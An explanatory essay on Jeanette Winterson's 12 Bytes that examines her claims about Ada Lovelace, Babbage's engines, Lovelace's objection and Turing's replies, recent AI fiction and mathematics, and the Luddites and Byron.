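# Jeanette Winterson on Ada Lovelace, Charles Babbage and the Luddites in 12 Bytes

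## What is 12 Bytes, and what does it say about Lovelace and Babbage?

*12 Bytes* is a book of twelve essays about artificial intelligence by the English novelist Jeanette Winterson. It came out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and began with her research for *Frankissstein* (2019), a novel that reworks Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* with robots and AI. Winterson is a professor of new writing at the University of Manchester and calls herself a storyteller by trade.

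In the introduction, extracted in Penguin's *12 Bytes* (2023), Winterson says the essays are not a history of AI. She wants "readers who imagine they are not much interested in AI" to find its stories engaging and sometimes frightening. She prefers the term "alternative intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", because a different kind of intelligence might offer humans alternatives when their own has brought them close to war and climate breakdown.

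The essays fall into four parts, or "zones". Allington's *Freewheeling Futures* gives the title of the first as "The Past", while Fantasy Literature's review, *12 Bytes*, gives it as "How we got here". The others are "What's Your Superpower", "Sex and Other Stories" and "The Future". The book opens with "Love(Lace) Actually", about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and the inventor Charles Babbage. The next essay, "A Loom with a View", is about the mechanised textile trade that the Luddites fought.

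Winterson explains this starting point in *More Life Into a Time Without Boundaries*, a shorter extract from the introduction. Years of reading about future technology had left her without the bigger picture, and she wanted to know how we got here. She comes from Lancashire, where the first huge cotton factories stood, and finds it striking that all this began only 250 years ago. She also wanted to know why so few women seemed interested in computing, and whether that had always been so.

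Both reviewers noticed how quickly Winterson moves through the history. Allington sensed that she had left out complications, and Fantasy Literature's reviewer found the Lovelace essay solid but familiar and the loom essay superficial. Some of the details she skips change the story.

### Winterson's Lovelace

Ada Lovelace was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron, but she grew up with her mother, who left him when Ada was five weeks old. Lady Byron, a capable mathematician, feared that Ada would inherit his temperament and gave her a strict mathematical education. O'Shea (2019), in *What Ada Lovelace can teach us about digital technology*, names William Frend and the logician Augustus De Morgan among her tutors. De Morgan warned Lady Byron that the mental strain of serious mathematics was beyond a woman's physical strength. Lovelace met Babbage in 1833, when she was 17 and he was in his forties.

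Winterson pairs Lovelace with Mary Shelley as someone who "saw [AI] coming", a line quoted in a Kirkus review on Barnes & Noble's page. Winterson's main claim is that Lovelace understood that if Babbage's machine "could be programmed to calculate something", then "it could be programmed to calculate anything", as Lauren Elkin quotes it in Air Mail's *12 Bytes*. Elkin adds that Lovelace described her work as "poetical science", a phrase from a plea to her mother that O'Shea quotes: "Will you give me poetical philosophy, poetical science?"

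### The two engines

Babbage designed two kinds of machine, and the step from "something" to "anything" applies to only one of them. The two are easy to confuse. In *A Dozen More Bytes*, a lecture on Winterson's book, Keane (2025) refers to a crank-handled adding machine "known as the Difference or Analytical Engine".

The Difference Engine was for making the numerical tables that navigators and astronomers relied on. Menabrea, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, traces it to a French project that divided such work among three groups of people. The third group, of about eighty people, filled in most of the values, and most of its members knew only how to add and subtract. Babbage thought a machine could do their part.

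The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 show how the method works. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. This means each new square can be found by addition, without multiplying. The gap between 4 and 9 is 5, so the next gap is 5 + 2 = 7 and the next square is 9 + 7 = 16. The gap after that is 7 + 2 = 9, which gives 16 + 9 = 25. The method works for any polynomial (a sum of powers of a variable, such as x³ + 2x), because if you take differences often enough they become constant. Polynomials can also approximate logarithms and sines over short stretches, provided someone works out fresh starting values from time to time.

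Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the machine could "do nothing but add", and described its whole purpose as repeating a single addition six times across seven columns of wheels. Even an ingenious operator could not turn it into a general calculator.

Babbage never finished the Difference Engine. Rojas (2023), in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*, attributes this mainly to his habit of improving the design. While working on it, he had the idea of feeding the results from the last column back to the first, which would let the machine go beyond polynomials. He called this the machine that "eats its own tail". From about 1833 he developed the idea into the Analytical Engine, which he redesigned for most of his remaining life and left unbuilt.

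The Analytical Engine keeps numbers in what Babbage calls the store and does arithmetic in what he calls the mill, terms he uses in his 1864 memoir, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*. The store consists of columns of wheels, each column holding one number, and he planned for a thousand columns of fifty digits. The mill adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. He expected it to do either sixty additions or one multiplication of two fifty-digit numbers in a minute.

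Two strings of punched cards run the machine. An operation card sets the mill to one of the four kinds of arithmetic. Variable cards select columns of the store, and each operation needs three of them, two to fetch the numbers for the mill and one to send the answer to a column. Babbage's son Henry illustrated this with the formula (ab + c)d, in a passage on Fourmilab's *The Analytical Engine*. The numbers a, b, c and d go in columns 1 to 4. Variable cards bring a and b to the mill, an operation card multiplies them, and another variable card sends the product to column 5. The product then returns to the mill, which adds c and then multiplies the sum by d. Starting with 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mill produces 6, then 10, then 50. To work the formula for other numbers, the operator changes the numbers in the columns and uses the same cards.

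The Engine's cards came from Joseph-Marie Jacquard's loom, in which holes in a chain of pasteboard cards controlled the pattern of the cloth. Babbage thought the likeness between the two machines nearly perfect. A weaver can run the same cards with white or coloured thread and get the same pattern. In the Engine, the cards carry the formula, which can likewise be used with different numbers.

Winterson links weaving to computing. Stubbings, in *The internet of things*, takes her to mean that the idea of the Analytical Engine flowed from innovations in weaving, but Babbage's drawings are evidence only of a narrower influence. A plan of December 1835 already shows a store and a mill. Rojas reports that the historian Allan Bromley, who first deciphered the drawings, dated the punched cards to June 1836. Until then Babbage meant to control the machine with barrels, which were cylinders studded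 with pins like those in a music box, and a new calculation would have required moving the pins. So the general machine came from the Difference Engine, and the loom supplied a much better way of giving it instructions.

The Engine still took a great deal from the Jacquard loom. A chain of cards can be as long as the problem requires, and the operator can put it away and use it again years later. Lovelace's own writing also supports Winterson. She saw the cards as the real distinction between the two engines, and wrote that Babbage had left arithmetic behind "the moment the idea of applying the cards had occurred". In her best-known sentence, the Engine weaves "algebraical patterns just as the Jacquard-loom weaves flowers and leaves".

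The machine could also choose which cards to follow next, an ability with no obvious counterpart in a loom following a fixed chain of cards. When Babbage presented the design in Turin in 1840, a professor named Mossotti asked how the machine could choose between two courses if the person who prepared the cards could not know in advance which would be right. Babbage answered with a mechanism. If a column holds 423 and the mill subtracts 511, the wheels roll back past zero to a long row of nines, and the carry off the top wheel moves an arm. The arm can turn the cards forward to a new group or back to repeat an old one. Programmers now call these a conditional branch and a loop.

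### The Bernoulli program

Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer who heard Babbage speak in Turin, published an account in French in October 1842. Lovelace translated it. Babbage asked why she had not written a paper of her own, then suggested that she add notes to the translation. Her seven Notes, A to G, appeared with the translation in 1843 and were about three times as long as the original.

Most of Lovelace's reputation rests on the program in Note G. It computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear, for example, in the formulas for summing the squares, cubes or higher powers of the whole numbers. She knew of easier ways to compute them but chose a hard one to show off the Engine.

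Her starting point is an equation that defines the numbers, which she labelled B1, B3, B5 and so on (modern books call them B2, B4, B6):

x/(eˣ − 1) = 1 − x/2 + B1·x²/2! + B3·x⁴/4! + B5·x⁶/6! + …

Here 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Multiply both sides by (eˣ − 1)/x, and the left side becomes 1. On the right, then, everything attached to a power of x has to cancel. Writing out that condition for x²ⁿ and clearing the fractions gives the formula for the program:

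0 = −½·(2n−1)/(2n+1) + B1·(2n/2) + B3·2n(2n−1)(2n−2)/(2·3·4) + …

For any whole number n, the series is finite, and its last term is the only Bernoulli number still unknown. The earlier terms use numbers that the Engine has already found.

The Engine starts with n = 1. The first card doubles n to get 2. The next few cards subtract 1 from that and add 1 to it to get 1 and 3, divide these to get 1/3, halve the result to get 1/6, and subtract it from an empty column to leave −1/6. The only other term is B1 times 1, so B1 = 1/6. Card 7 tests whether this number is complete by subtracting 1 from n, and a result of zero means it is. The Engine then puts B1 on column 21 of the store, increases n to 2 and goes back to the first card.

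With n = 2, the same cards produce −½ × 3/5, or −3/10. The test now gives 1 instead of zero, so the Engine continues. It calculates 2n/2, which is 2, and multiplies it by B1 from column 21 to get 1/3. Adding that to −3/10 gives 1/30. The next test gives zero. The remaining term has to cancel 1/30, so B3 is −1/30, which goes on column 22. Lovelace left the plus and minus signs of the Bernoulli numbers out of her printed table, remarking that the Engine would produce them correctly.

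| n | First term | Terms from stored numbers | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/6 | none | B1 = 1/6 |
| 2 | −3/10 | 2·B1 = 1/3 | B3 = −1/30 |
| 3 | −5/14 | 3·B1 + 5·B3 = 1/3 | B5 = 1/42 |
| 4 | −7/18 | 4·B1 + 14·B3 + (28/3)·B5 = 19/45 | B7 = −1/30 |

The last row is the case Lovelace set out in full. The Engine reuses its cards as well as its results. The Bernoulli number B1 takes nine operation cards, B3 fourteen and B5 twenty-five. Later Bernoulli numbers need no additional cards, because for each one the machine goes back to cards 13 to 23 and runs them one more time.

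On every pass the Engine has to fetch its Bernoulli number from the next column along, so the variable cards cannot be quite identical each time. Lovelace wrote that the arrangement of the cards would easily provide for this. But in a July 1843 letter to Babbage, she admitted that she had avoided committing herself on whether the change would need new cards, and thought she had done it "admirably and diplomatically". The table also has a mistake in its fourth operation, which divides 2n+1 by 2n−1 when the formula needs the reverse. Running the table would have exposed the mistake, but there was no Engine to run it on.

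### Was she the first programmer?

On dates alone, Lovelace's program was not the first. *The first computer program* (Rojas, 2023) describes a sheet in Babbage's papers headed "4 August 1837", six years before Lovelace's Notes. It solves a pair of equations, ax + by + c = 0 and a′x + b′y + c′ = 0. Babbage puts the six coefficients in the store, then lists seven operations that give x and, in a second version, six more that give y. The layout is much like Lovelace's, with a row for each operation and a column for each place in the store. Babbage wrote 26 such examples between 1836 and 1841.

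It is harder to say how much of the Bernoulli program was Lovelace's. Babbage's recollection, written twenty years later, supports both sides. He wrote that she chose the illustrations and did the algebra for all of them except the Bernoulli numbers, which he had offered to do to save her trouble. He added that she sent his work back after finding "a grave mistake" in it. One of her letters to him also supports both sides, since she proposes the Bernoulli numbers as an example but asks him for "the necessary data and formulae".

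Fuegi and Francis (2003), in *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes*, print that letter with the date 10 July 1843. She probably wrote it earlier, since her letters of 4 July already discuss the repetition of cards 13 to 23. In the letters they collect, she draws up the table and diagram, corrects a muddle over the variable cards that she blamed on both herself and Babbage, and scolds him for altering her text. On this evidence, he supplied the formula, she turned it into steps for the machine, and they often checked each other's work.

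Some have doubted that she was capable of it. Bromley dismissed her for years as mathematically weak, and Dorothy Stein's biography *Ada: A Life and a Legacy* (1985) took a similar view. One argument is that Lovelace carried over into English a misprint in Menabrea's French, "cos." where he meant "cas". Fuegi and Francis reply that Babbage also missed it when he read the proofs, which seems fair.

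Better evidence has come from Lovelace's lessons with De Morgan. Christopher Hollings, Ursula Martin and Adrian Rice re-examined the correspondence and published a reappraisal in 2017. The historian Misa (2022), in *Comment on* "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?", thinks their work must overturn Bromley's judgement. Misa was answering Herbert Bruderer, who had cited the Babbage experts Bromley and Doron Swade to argue that people celebrate her unjustly. Misa still doesn't call her the first programmer, because nobody spoke of programming a computer until decades later. He credits her instead with the step-by-step method for the Bernoulli numbers. That looks about right, because Babbage's sheet of 1837 runs straight from top to bottom, while her table has a test and a loop inside a loop, and she published it.

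### Numbers that stand for other things

Lovelace's argument in Note A gives her a stronger claim to credit than having programmed first. She observed that the Engine's operations are separate from the things it operates on, so it might act on things other than number if their relations followed suitable rules. For example, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in that form, "the engine might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She added that she did not know whether Babbage had ever looked at his machine in this way. In Note G, she also denied that the Engine had any pretensions to "originate" anything.

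Swade, whom Bruderer counts among the sceptics, gives Lovelace full credit for seeing that a number could represent a letter or a musical note, and that a machine for working on numbers could therefore work by rule on symbols of any kind. Swade told Fuegi and Francis that Babbage's engines could handle algebra in a narrow sense, but that Babbage always treated a number as a quantity. He calls Lovelace's insight the step from calculation to computation and says she made it explicitly in 1843. She was describing what such a machine could do in principle, and she wrote no program for music.

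Winterson's sentence about "something" and "anything" blurs this. Babbage himself had claimed by 1835 that the Engine could calculate anything. In a letter to the Brussels academy, which the editor of Menabrea's paper reprinted, he announced a machine that would find the value of any function built from ordinary arithmetic, powers and roots. Lovelace agreed, but said its powers were limited by our knowledge of the laws of analysis. She added the idea that the numbers need not represent quantities, which is a better reason for Winterson to start a book about AI with her.

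## Can a machine originate anything?

Lovelace opened Note G by warning that people would overrate the Analytical Engine at first and then, once disappointed, underrate it. As part of that warning, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing called this "Lady Lovelace's objection" and treated it as an argument against thinking machines, which he answered.

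Lovelace's next sentence, less famous but more exact, says that the Engine could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Somebody had to know the method before the machine could carry it out.

Lovelace's objection left room for results that nobody had seen before. In Note A she imagined the Engine composing music, which might be new, but people would have supplied the rules. In Note F she suggested making up an arbitrary law for a series and having the Engine work on it, to get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted this would be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". Her objection concerns where the method comes from, so a machine can produce unexpected output without refuting it.

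### Turing's replies

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and has to decide which is which. Turing then answered nine objections to the idea of machine intelligence, the sixth of which is Lovelace's.

Turing first considered the evidence Lovelace had. He had found the quotation in a 1949 work by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who added that her words did not rule out a machine that could learn, and meant only that the machines of her time did not seem able to. Turing agreed. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any such computer can originate something, the Engine could then have done so too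 with the right program. Babbage's store would have held only about 166,000 binary digits, though, and Turing thought his game might need up to a billion. His reply shows that the objection does not prove machines can never originate anything, but it does not show that any machine can.

Some critics put the objection more strongly and say that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing asked whether people can, since someone's original work may have grown from a seed that a teacher planted, or may follow from well-known general principles. He offered this only to parry the criticism "for a moment", and it does no more than that, because it brings people down to the level of machines without showing that machines can do anything more, and because somebody must have thought of the general principles in the first place.

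Other critics say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", because he worked out hurriedly what they would do and got it wrong. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that finding a person or a book surprising takes the same creative act. This is his weakest point, because a surprise may reveal only what the observer failed to work out, as when a pipe bursts unexpectedly.

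He was more convincing about why people expect no surprises. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact knows at once everything that follows from it. If that were true, there would be no value in working out the consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. Lovelace would have accepted all this, since the Engine was worth building only because people cannot see the consequences of their formulas without working them out. His reply refutes the claim that following rules never yields anything new, but she had not made that claim.

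Turing's last reply is in the paper's section on learning machines. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which would be simpler than one for an adult's, and then educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments would make it less likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it seems strange to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

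This is the reply that addresses Lovelace's words directly. Large language models are roughly this kind of machine. Developers choose the training text and procedure, but they do not write the rules by which the model picks its next word. Turing's account also shows the limit of this reply. He describes learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", so the pupil may find a method that the teacher never knew, but the teacher still decides what counts as success.

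He also wondered whether a machine could respond to our ideas with ideas of its own. He suggested that most human minds are like an atomic pile below critical size, in that an idea from outside causes a small disturbance that dies away. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He admitted that the comparison proved nothing and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

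### Did Lovelace inspire the Turing test?

In the introduction to *12 Bytes*, extracted on Penguin's site, Winterson calls Lovelace the genius "who inspired Alan Turing to devise the Turing Test". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, instead traces the test to a dispute about minds and computers that ran through 1949 and included two seminars at Manchester University, in October and December.

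The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, one of Turing's opponents, said in a lecture that year that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing had been content to start with chess, but Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi demanded that a machine master human language, which explains why the test is a conversation.

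Lovelace did have a part in the dispute, through Hartree's quotation of her, but Turing brings her in only after he has set out the test, because he needs to answer her argument. Winterson later described this more accurately in a conversation at the Sydney Writers' Festival, apparently in May 2025, when she said that Turing had gone back to Lovelace's objection and asked, "is she right?"

### "She was right then"

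When Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, brought up Lovelace's remark that the Engine could not originate anything, Winterson answered that "she was right then". Winterson left open whether Lovelace is still right, and thought we were not even at the middle of the story. UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI* has the transcript of their conversation.

"Right then" is a fair judgement of Lovelace's statement if it refers to what anyone in 1843 could have got the Engine to do. But if Turing was right that the Engine was universal, her statement did not become false when somebody invented a different kind of machine. Later machines had more storage and speed, and, above all, people knew more about programming.

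Winterson also guessed at Lovelace's motive, though she ended with "I don't know". She suggested that Lovelace, as Byron's daughter, saw poetry as the highest art and so "wasn't having" a machine of Babbage's writing it. The Notes give this little support. The passage in Note G is about mathematics and does not mention poetry. If Lovelace had wanted to protect the arts from machines, she would hardly have suggested that the Engine might compose music. She also denied it originality in mathematics, the subject she hoped it would serve best. The reason she gave was that people might form exaggerated ideas of a new invention.

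### The story about grief

By the time of that conversation, Winterson had already praised a piece of machine fiction in print. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a short story by an unreleased model on X. In the post, which a scholar reads aloud in a Project Narrative podcast (2025), he called the model "good at creative writing" and said that nothing written by AI had really struck him before. He had asked for a metafictional story, one about its own making, on AI and grief. The narrator is an AI that compares the grief of a visitor called Mila with its own loss of memory between sessions.

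Winterson, writing in the *Guardian*, called the story "beautiful and moving". Ingram, who also liked it, reports in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* that Winterson thinks machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". Winterson saw the story as an example of the alternative intelligence she had written about in *12 Bytes*, and valued it for being "other".

The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) collects the opinions that several writers then gave the *Guardian*. The novelist Kamila Shamsie said that if a master's student had handed in the story, she would never have suspected AI and would have been excited about the writer. By the third sentence she had stopped examining it and was enjoying it. Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness" in it and compared a reader who felt a bond with the model to a bird in love with its reflection in a window. David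 Baddiel thought much of the story was sound without sense, but found it clever that the story used a human emotion to undercut the machine's pretensions to humanity. Tracy Chevalier blamed Altman's prompt, because asking for metafiction was bound to produce navel-gazing.

In Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, a novelist critiqued the story as if a student had submitted it. The novelist liked the premise and a passage in which the narrator loses the knowledge that selenium tastes of rubber bands, but objected that the idea never develops and that the reader never learns what Mila is grieving for. The novelist also found that the metaphors don't make sense on close reading, since one passage mixes nails and scaffolding with cloth, dye and a magic spell. The phrase "democracy of ghosts", which Baddiel picked out, already appears in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, and nobody can say whether the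 model was alluding to it. The novelist also noticed that Winterson says very little about the story itself in her article, and suspected that she loved the idea of loving an AI story.

That seems a little harsh, but her praise is weak evidence that the model originated anything. All of these readers knew that a machine had written the story. Counter Craft argues that this knowledge leads some people to dismiss AI writing without reading it and others to praise lines they would ignore in a human's work. Shamsie's remark about her student is a guess about how she would have read the story if she hadn't known a machine wrote it.

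A dispute in May 2026 came closer to a blind reading. The judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had chosen "The Serpent in the Grove" as a regional winner over 7,806 other entries. An essay in the New Statesman alleged that AI had written the story, citing its odd similes and a detection program that rated it "100% AI written". The foundation that runs the prize replied that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI. Neither a detector's score nor a habit of style can prove who wrote a story, so nobody can yet count this prize as a success for machine fiction.

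With Walsh, Winterson claimed less for the OpenAI story than she had in the *Guardian*. She said it had structure, and that if she had received it as a teacher, "we could work with it". She called ChatGPT's ordinary writing banal and said a sonnet it had written for Walsh's book was rubbish.

### Does a writer have to suffer?

Walsh disagreed with her about the story, and he read out an argument by the musician Nick Cave, whose fans had been sending him songs ChatGPT had written in his style. "Songs arise out of suffering," Cave wrote. "Data doesn't suffer." He argued that ChatGPT has been nowhere and endured nothing, so it can only produce a kind of burlesque of a song, even if listeners cannot tell the difference.

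Winterson called this fair but "not right". She said we know only a world in which people suffer, so we cannot tell whether art has to come from suffering. She added that myths everywhere describe a time before suffering, and that happy children who have not suffered are a beautiful thing.

Winterson may be right about suffering, but Cave made the broader point that ChatGPT has no inner life at all. A happy child does have an inner life. Winterson herself had told Walsh that AI can simulate emotion but cannot feel it, because it has no limbic system, the part of the brain most associated with emotion. So by her own account, the model did not feel the grief it wrote about.

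Cave's argument is close to Jefferson's demand for a sonnet that came from emotions felt, which Turing answered. He wrote that the only way to be certain that a machine feels is to be the machine, but that the same is true of other people, and we politely assume that they think. He imagined a machine answering questions about its sonnet. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", it replies that it wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", it says that would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. If a machine could keep answering like this, he thought, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance".

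A conversation like that would be good evidence that the machine understands its poem. It would be much weaker evidence of feeling, particularly for a large language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people with feelings. Turing allowed that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about the game.

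### Proofs that nobody knew how to order

The evidence against Lovelace's objection is much stronger in mathematics, her own subject, than in fiction. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946.

The problem is to find how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. Quanta Magazine calls the work innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved the result.

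Winterson had told Walsh that when humans run out of data they make "astonishing leaps" between things that seem unconnected, and that art has always been good at this. The counterexample to Erdős looks like such a leap.

More results followed in the summer. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, lists among them a theorem about games for two players who share quantum particles but cannot talk to each other. If they cannot be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning many rounds played at once falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student and counted the work among his proudest. He greeted the news with "a complicated mix of feelings".

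These proofs answer Lovelace's objection as she worded it. Nobody knew the steps, so nobody could have ordered the model to carry them out, and it found mathematical truths that people had not anticipated. Turing's reply about learning machines has turned out to be the important one.

These examples do not show a machine choosing its own aim. OpenAI's staff picked the problems, and Noam Brown, who works there, said that they had tried other major problems without success. The model presumably set itself smaller goals along the way, as anyone does in a long proof, but people gave it the question. A person also set the task for the story about grief, which is why Chevalier could blame Altman for its subject. The mathematician Terence Tao, in an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, expects people to keep the creative parts of mathematics while AI does most of the technical work. Lovelace imagined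 a similar division when she called the Engine "the executive right-hand of abstract algebra". The Erdős result makes that division hard to maintain, unless the creative part means deciding which questions are worth asking.

A proof also needs no experience behind it, since anyone with the training can check the steps, whether or not the prover felt anything. The New Statesman essay uses this to explain why AI has gone further in mathematics than in literature. A model can generate proofs, test them and learn from the ones that work, but no program can reliably tell a masterpiece from an imitation. Better methods might overcome that obstacle. The essay also gives Cave's reason, that good writing comes out of a human life, and better training would not give a model such a life.

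Winterson has since moved closer to Cave. In Shanghai on 12 August 2026, less than two weeks after Yuen's post, she told an audience that AI only keeps copying the things we call books. An AI company had loaded her own works onto its servers and paid her well for them. Zhu Jieshu (2026), in *珍妮特·温特森* ("Jeanette Winterson"), reports her saying that AI focuses on the product and humans on the process. Her example was the composer Max Richter, whom Google DeepMind had invited to play Beethoven. She said the company treated composing as a problem to solve faster, whereas we love the process.

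"Only copying" poorly describes a system that can find a new theorem, though she was speaking about books. Her point about process is stronger because it does not depend on how good the machine's work becomes. Someone who writes a story to make sense of a death needs to do the writing, and would not get the same thing from a model's story, even a better one.

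## What does Winterson say about the Luddites, and is her history right?

Winterson defended process over product in the work of writers and composers. The textile workers of the Industrial Revolution had a more pressing reason to care about process, because their livelihoods depended on it.

The Luddites were skilled textile workers who, mainly between 1811 and 1816, broke machines they blamed for low wages, lost jobs and shoddy goods. They signed threatening letters with the name Ned Ludd, supposedly a Nottinghamshire apprentice who had flattened his knitting frame with a hammer. "Luddite" now means someone blindly hostile to technology. In *Engines of Mischief*, Randall (2006) traces that meaning to the Victorians' pride in their industry and thinks it unfair to the Luddites, whose quarrels differed from region to region.

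### Which machines they broke

The attacks began in the stocking trade around Nottingham, where most knitters rented their frames and earned a set price for each piece. The dispute was over wide frames, which had long produced cloth for pantaloons without anyone objecting. The trouble started when some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, used them for stockings. On an ordinary frame the knitter shaped the whole stocking, but a wide frame made flat cloth to be cut up and sewn together. These "cut-ups" took less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices and pay less for it. The knitters also thought such poor stockings would ruin the trade's reputation.

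At first they only removed the jack-wires from the offending frames, which disabled the frames without lasting damage. On 11 March 1811, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd in the village of Arnold smashed about fifty frames. That November, men forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell and broke all the wide frames but left the standard ones alone, though they also broke the furniture.

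In a letter of February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate wrote that the Luddites' main motive was resentment of hosiers who underpaid. He reported that one frame-breaker had taken some cloths, which were returned the next day. But a reward poster from the same winter describes an attack on George Ball's workshop, where the Luddites broke five frames even though all of them were working at the full price.

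In Yorkshire the machine itself threatened the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame did the same work but required much less skill. From February 1812 croppers raided small workshops around Huddersfield. When they attacked William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds in April, Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fired on them, and two attackers died. Later that month a gunman killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

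In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers who worked at home attacked factories with steam-powered looms, often during riots over food prices. On 24 April a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 of these looms.

The whole country was in trouble by then because war with Napoleon had closed European markets, the United States had shut its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 had been poor. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, argues that machinery alone cannot have been the main cause, because the attacks ended when trade reopened, food became cheaper and employers made some concessions. That is plausible for Nottingham, but less so for the croppers, whose trade the shearing frame would have destroyed in any case. The government had also sent in spies and soldiers, so it is hard to know how much these improvements helped to end the attacks.

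### Did Byron vote alone?

The government sent thousands of troops to the counties where there was unrest. An Act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, but informers were so scarce that nobody had used it successfully. In February 1812 ministers proposed the death penalty, and the Frame Breaking Act became law on 20 March.

In Sydney, Winterson said that Byron was "the only person in Parliament at the time to vote against" the Frame Work Bill. She was wrong, because seventeen MPs voted against it in the House of Commons, where Byron, as a member of the House of Lords, had no vote. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records the Commons vote on the second reading as 94 to 17 and names all seventeen opponents.

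Byron made his first speech in the Lords on 27 February. According to Hansard, Lords Holland, Lauderdale, Grosvenor, Grenville and Grey also raised objections. The only recorded vote that day was on postponing the debate, which the opposition lost by 17 to 32. Hansard does not list the names, though Byron was presumably one of the 17. The Lords then gave the bill its second reading, and later its third, without a recorded vote. Hansard reports that Lords Carlisle and Moira spoke against it at the third reading. There is therefore no record of Byron voting against the bill itself, either alone or with others.

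Byron was unusual among the law's opponents in sympathising with the Luddites. Most condemned them and argued that the law would fail, because neighbours who would not inform on a man facing transportation were even less likely to help hang him. Sir Samuel Romilly, who led the argument in the Commons, called the frame-breaking "a monstrous evil". Byron also deplored the attacks, but he had seen the county and said that only "absolute want" could have driven honest people to them. He said the court would need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" to convict such a man. The title of Smithsonian Magazine's *Byron Was One of the Few Prominent Defenders of the Luddites* makes a safer claim.

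Winterson's other remark about the Act, that "the machine was more important than human life right then", is better supported. Charles Bathurst, an MP who supported the bill, told the Commons that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Four days after his own speech, Byron anonymously published the poem *An Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill* in the Morning Chronicle. He gives the government's admirers the line "Stockings fetch better prices than lives".

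The Act did little of what either side expected. Seventeen men were hanged in 1813, but judges seem to have sentenced them under older laws. Parliament then replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation before the Act was due to expire.

Meanwhile, the knitters petitioned Parliament in 1812 for a law to regulate their trade, but MPs weakened the bill and the Lords rejected it. Parliament had been willing to hang people for breaking frames, yet it would not regulate wages or quality. Winterson does not mention the petition in Sydney, although its failure supports her argument better than the story about Byron does.

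### What progress cost

Winterson has long been interested in the Luddites. BookBrowse notes that Byron defends them in her earlier novel *Frankissstein*, and a critic in the Sydney Review of Books writes that *12 Bytes* connects the present to the inequalities of the Industrial Revolution. She made the argument most directly in a conversation in Sydney, which UNSW Sydney transcribed. Schoolchildren learn that everything progressed, she said, but nobody talks about how the people who lived through the first decades of that progress suffered.

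Winterson thought the worst harm came from repetitive work that reduced a person to "a pair of hands". She thought long hours were less harmful, since farm workers had always put in long days. When Walsh called the weekend a gift of the Industrial Revolution, Winterson said it was hard won.

Her evidence came from Manchester, where she said the average life span was 30 and ten people might live in a basement with a pig in the yard. Thirty is about right for life expectancy at birth, the average age newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed the same. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney put it at around 30 in the largest provincial cities in the 1830s and 1840s, roughly ten years below the national figure.

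So many babies and small children died that they pulled the average down, and someone who reached 20 could expect to live well beyond 30. Edwin Chadwick's sanitary report of 1842 used a different measure, average age at death, and gave it as 17 for the families of Manchester labourers and 38 for those of professional people and gentry. A growing town full of young families has a low average age at death partly because so many of its inhabitants are children, so Chadwick's figures exaggerate the danger of living there. Winterson's number is sound as an average, but it is not the age at which a typical mill worker died.

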